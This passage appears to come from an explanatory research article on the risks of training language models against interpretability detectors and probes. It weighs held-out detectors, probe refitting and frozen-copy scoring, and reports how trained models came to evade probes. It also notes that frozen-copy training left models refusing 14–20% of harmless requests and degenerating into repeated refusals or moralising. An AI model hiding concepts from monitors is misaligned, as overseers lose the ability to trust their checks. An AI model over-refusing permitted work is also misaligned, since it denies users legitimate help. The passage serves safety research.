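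The benefit of a held-out detector depends on whether it misses the same bad models as the detector used in training. In the example of 1,000 models trained against a detector, 90 bad models and 855 good ones passed. Suppose a second detector, which nobody trained against, misses 20% of those bad models and rejects 5% of the good ones. About 812 good models and 18 bad ones remain, so 2.2% are bad. That share would be 7.2% if training against the first detector also raised the second one's miss rate to 70%.

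Wong and colleagues found evidence of such shared failures among language-model judges. Training against one judge lowered its accuracy by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. Two tools that work in very different ways might share fewer weaknesses, but Goodfire acknowledges that many successful interpretability tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should decide separately for each measure whether to train on it or hold it in reserve.

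Refitting the detector during training is another safeguard, but Nanda worries that doing it repeatedly will eventually produce a model that probes can't read. Fel and colleagues found some evidence for both the benefit and the risk. Refitting the background direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst group of birds from about 85% to 95%. In a small artificial network, however, refitting every 10 steps or more often left the unwanted concept almost invisible to linear probes, although the network still used it and a nonlinear probe could still read it. With 20 or more steps between refits, linear probes still worked. This was a single run of a toy model, but it suggests that fitting a new probe once, after training has finished, is safer than refitting one constantly during training.

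The third safeguard is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the model from before training. The copy processes the trained model's answers, so changes in the trained model's activations can't directly affect the score. Goodfire reports that this reduced false statements and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Fel and colleagues found that it cut harmful answers from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the original probe remained nearly as accurate as before. But the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, and with much longer training their answers turned into repeated refusals or long moralising passages that the frozen copy scored as harmless.

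Nanda defends research into these methods but doesn't claim that developers should already use them on their most advanced models. One critic replying to the post fears that companies will use any helpful technique until someone proves that it hides problems. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test for this, but agrees that finding out how dangerous the techniques are should be a high priority.

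An open-ended search benefits less from these safeguards than a probe for a known concept. Researchers can train a new SAE or NLA on the changed model without any labels, so the tool needn't become outdated. But if the new tool shows no sign of a danger that the old one revealed, they may have no labelled examples for checking whether the danger has gone or the tool now misses it. They can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the cause of a finding instead of penalising the model for what the tool detects. For instance, removing the faulty translations that seem to have made Claude answer in Russian wouldn't directly train the model to change what an NLA detects.
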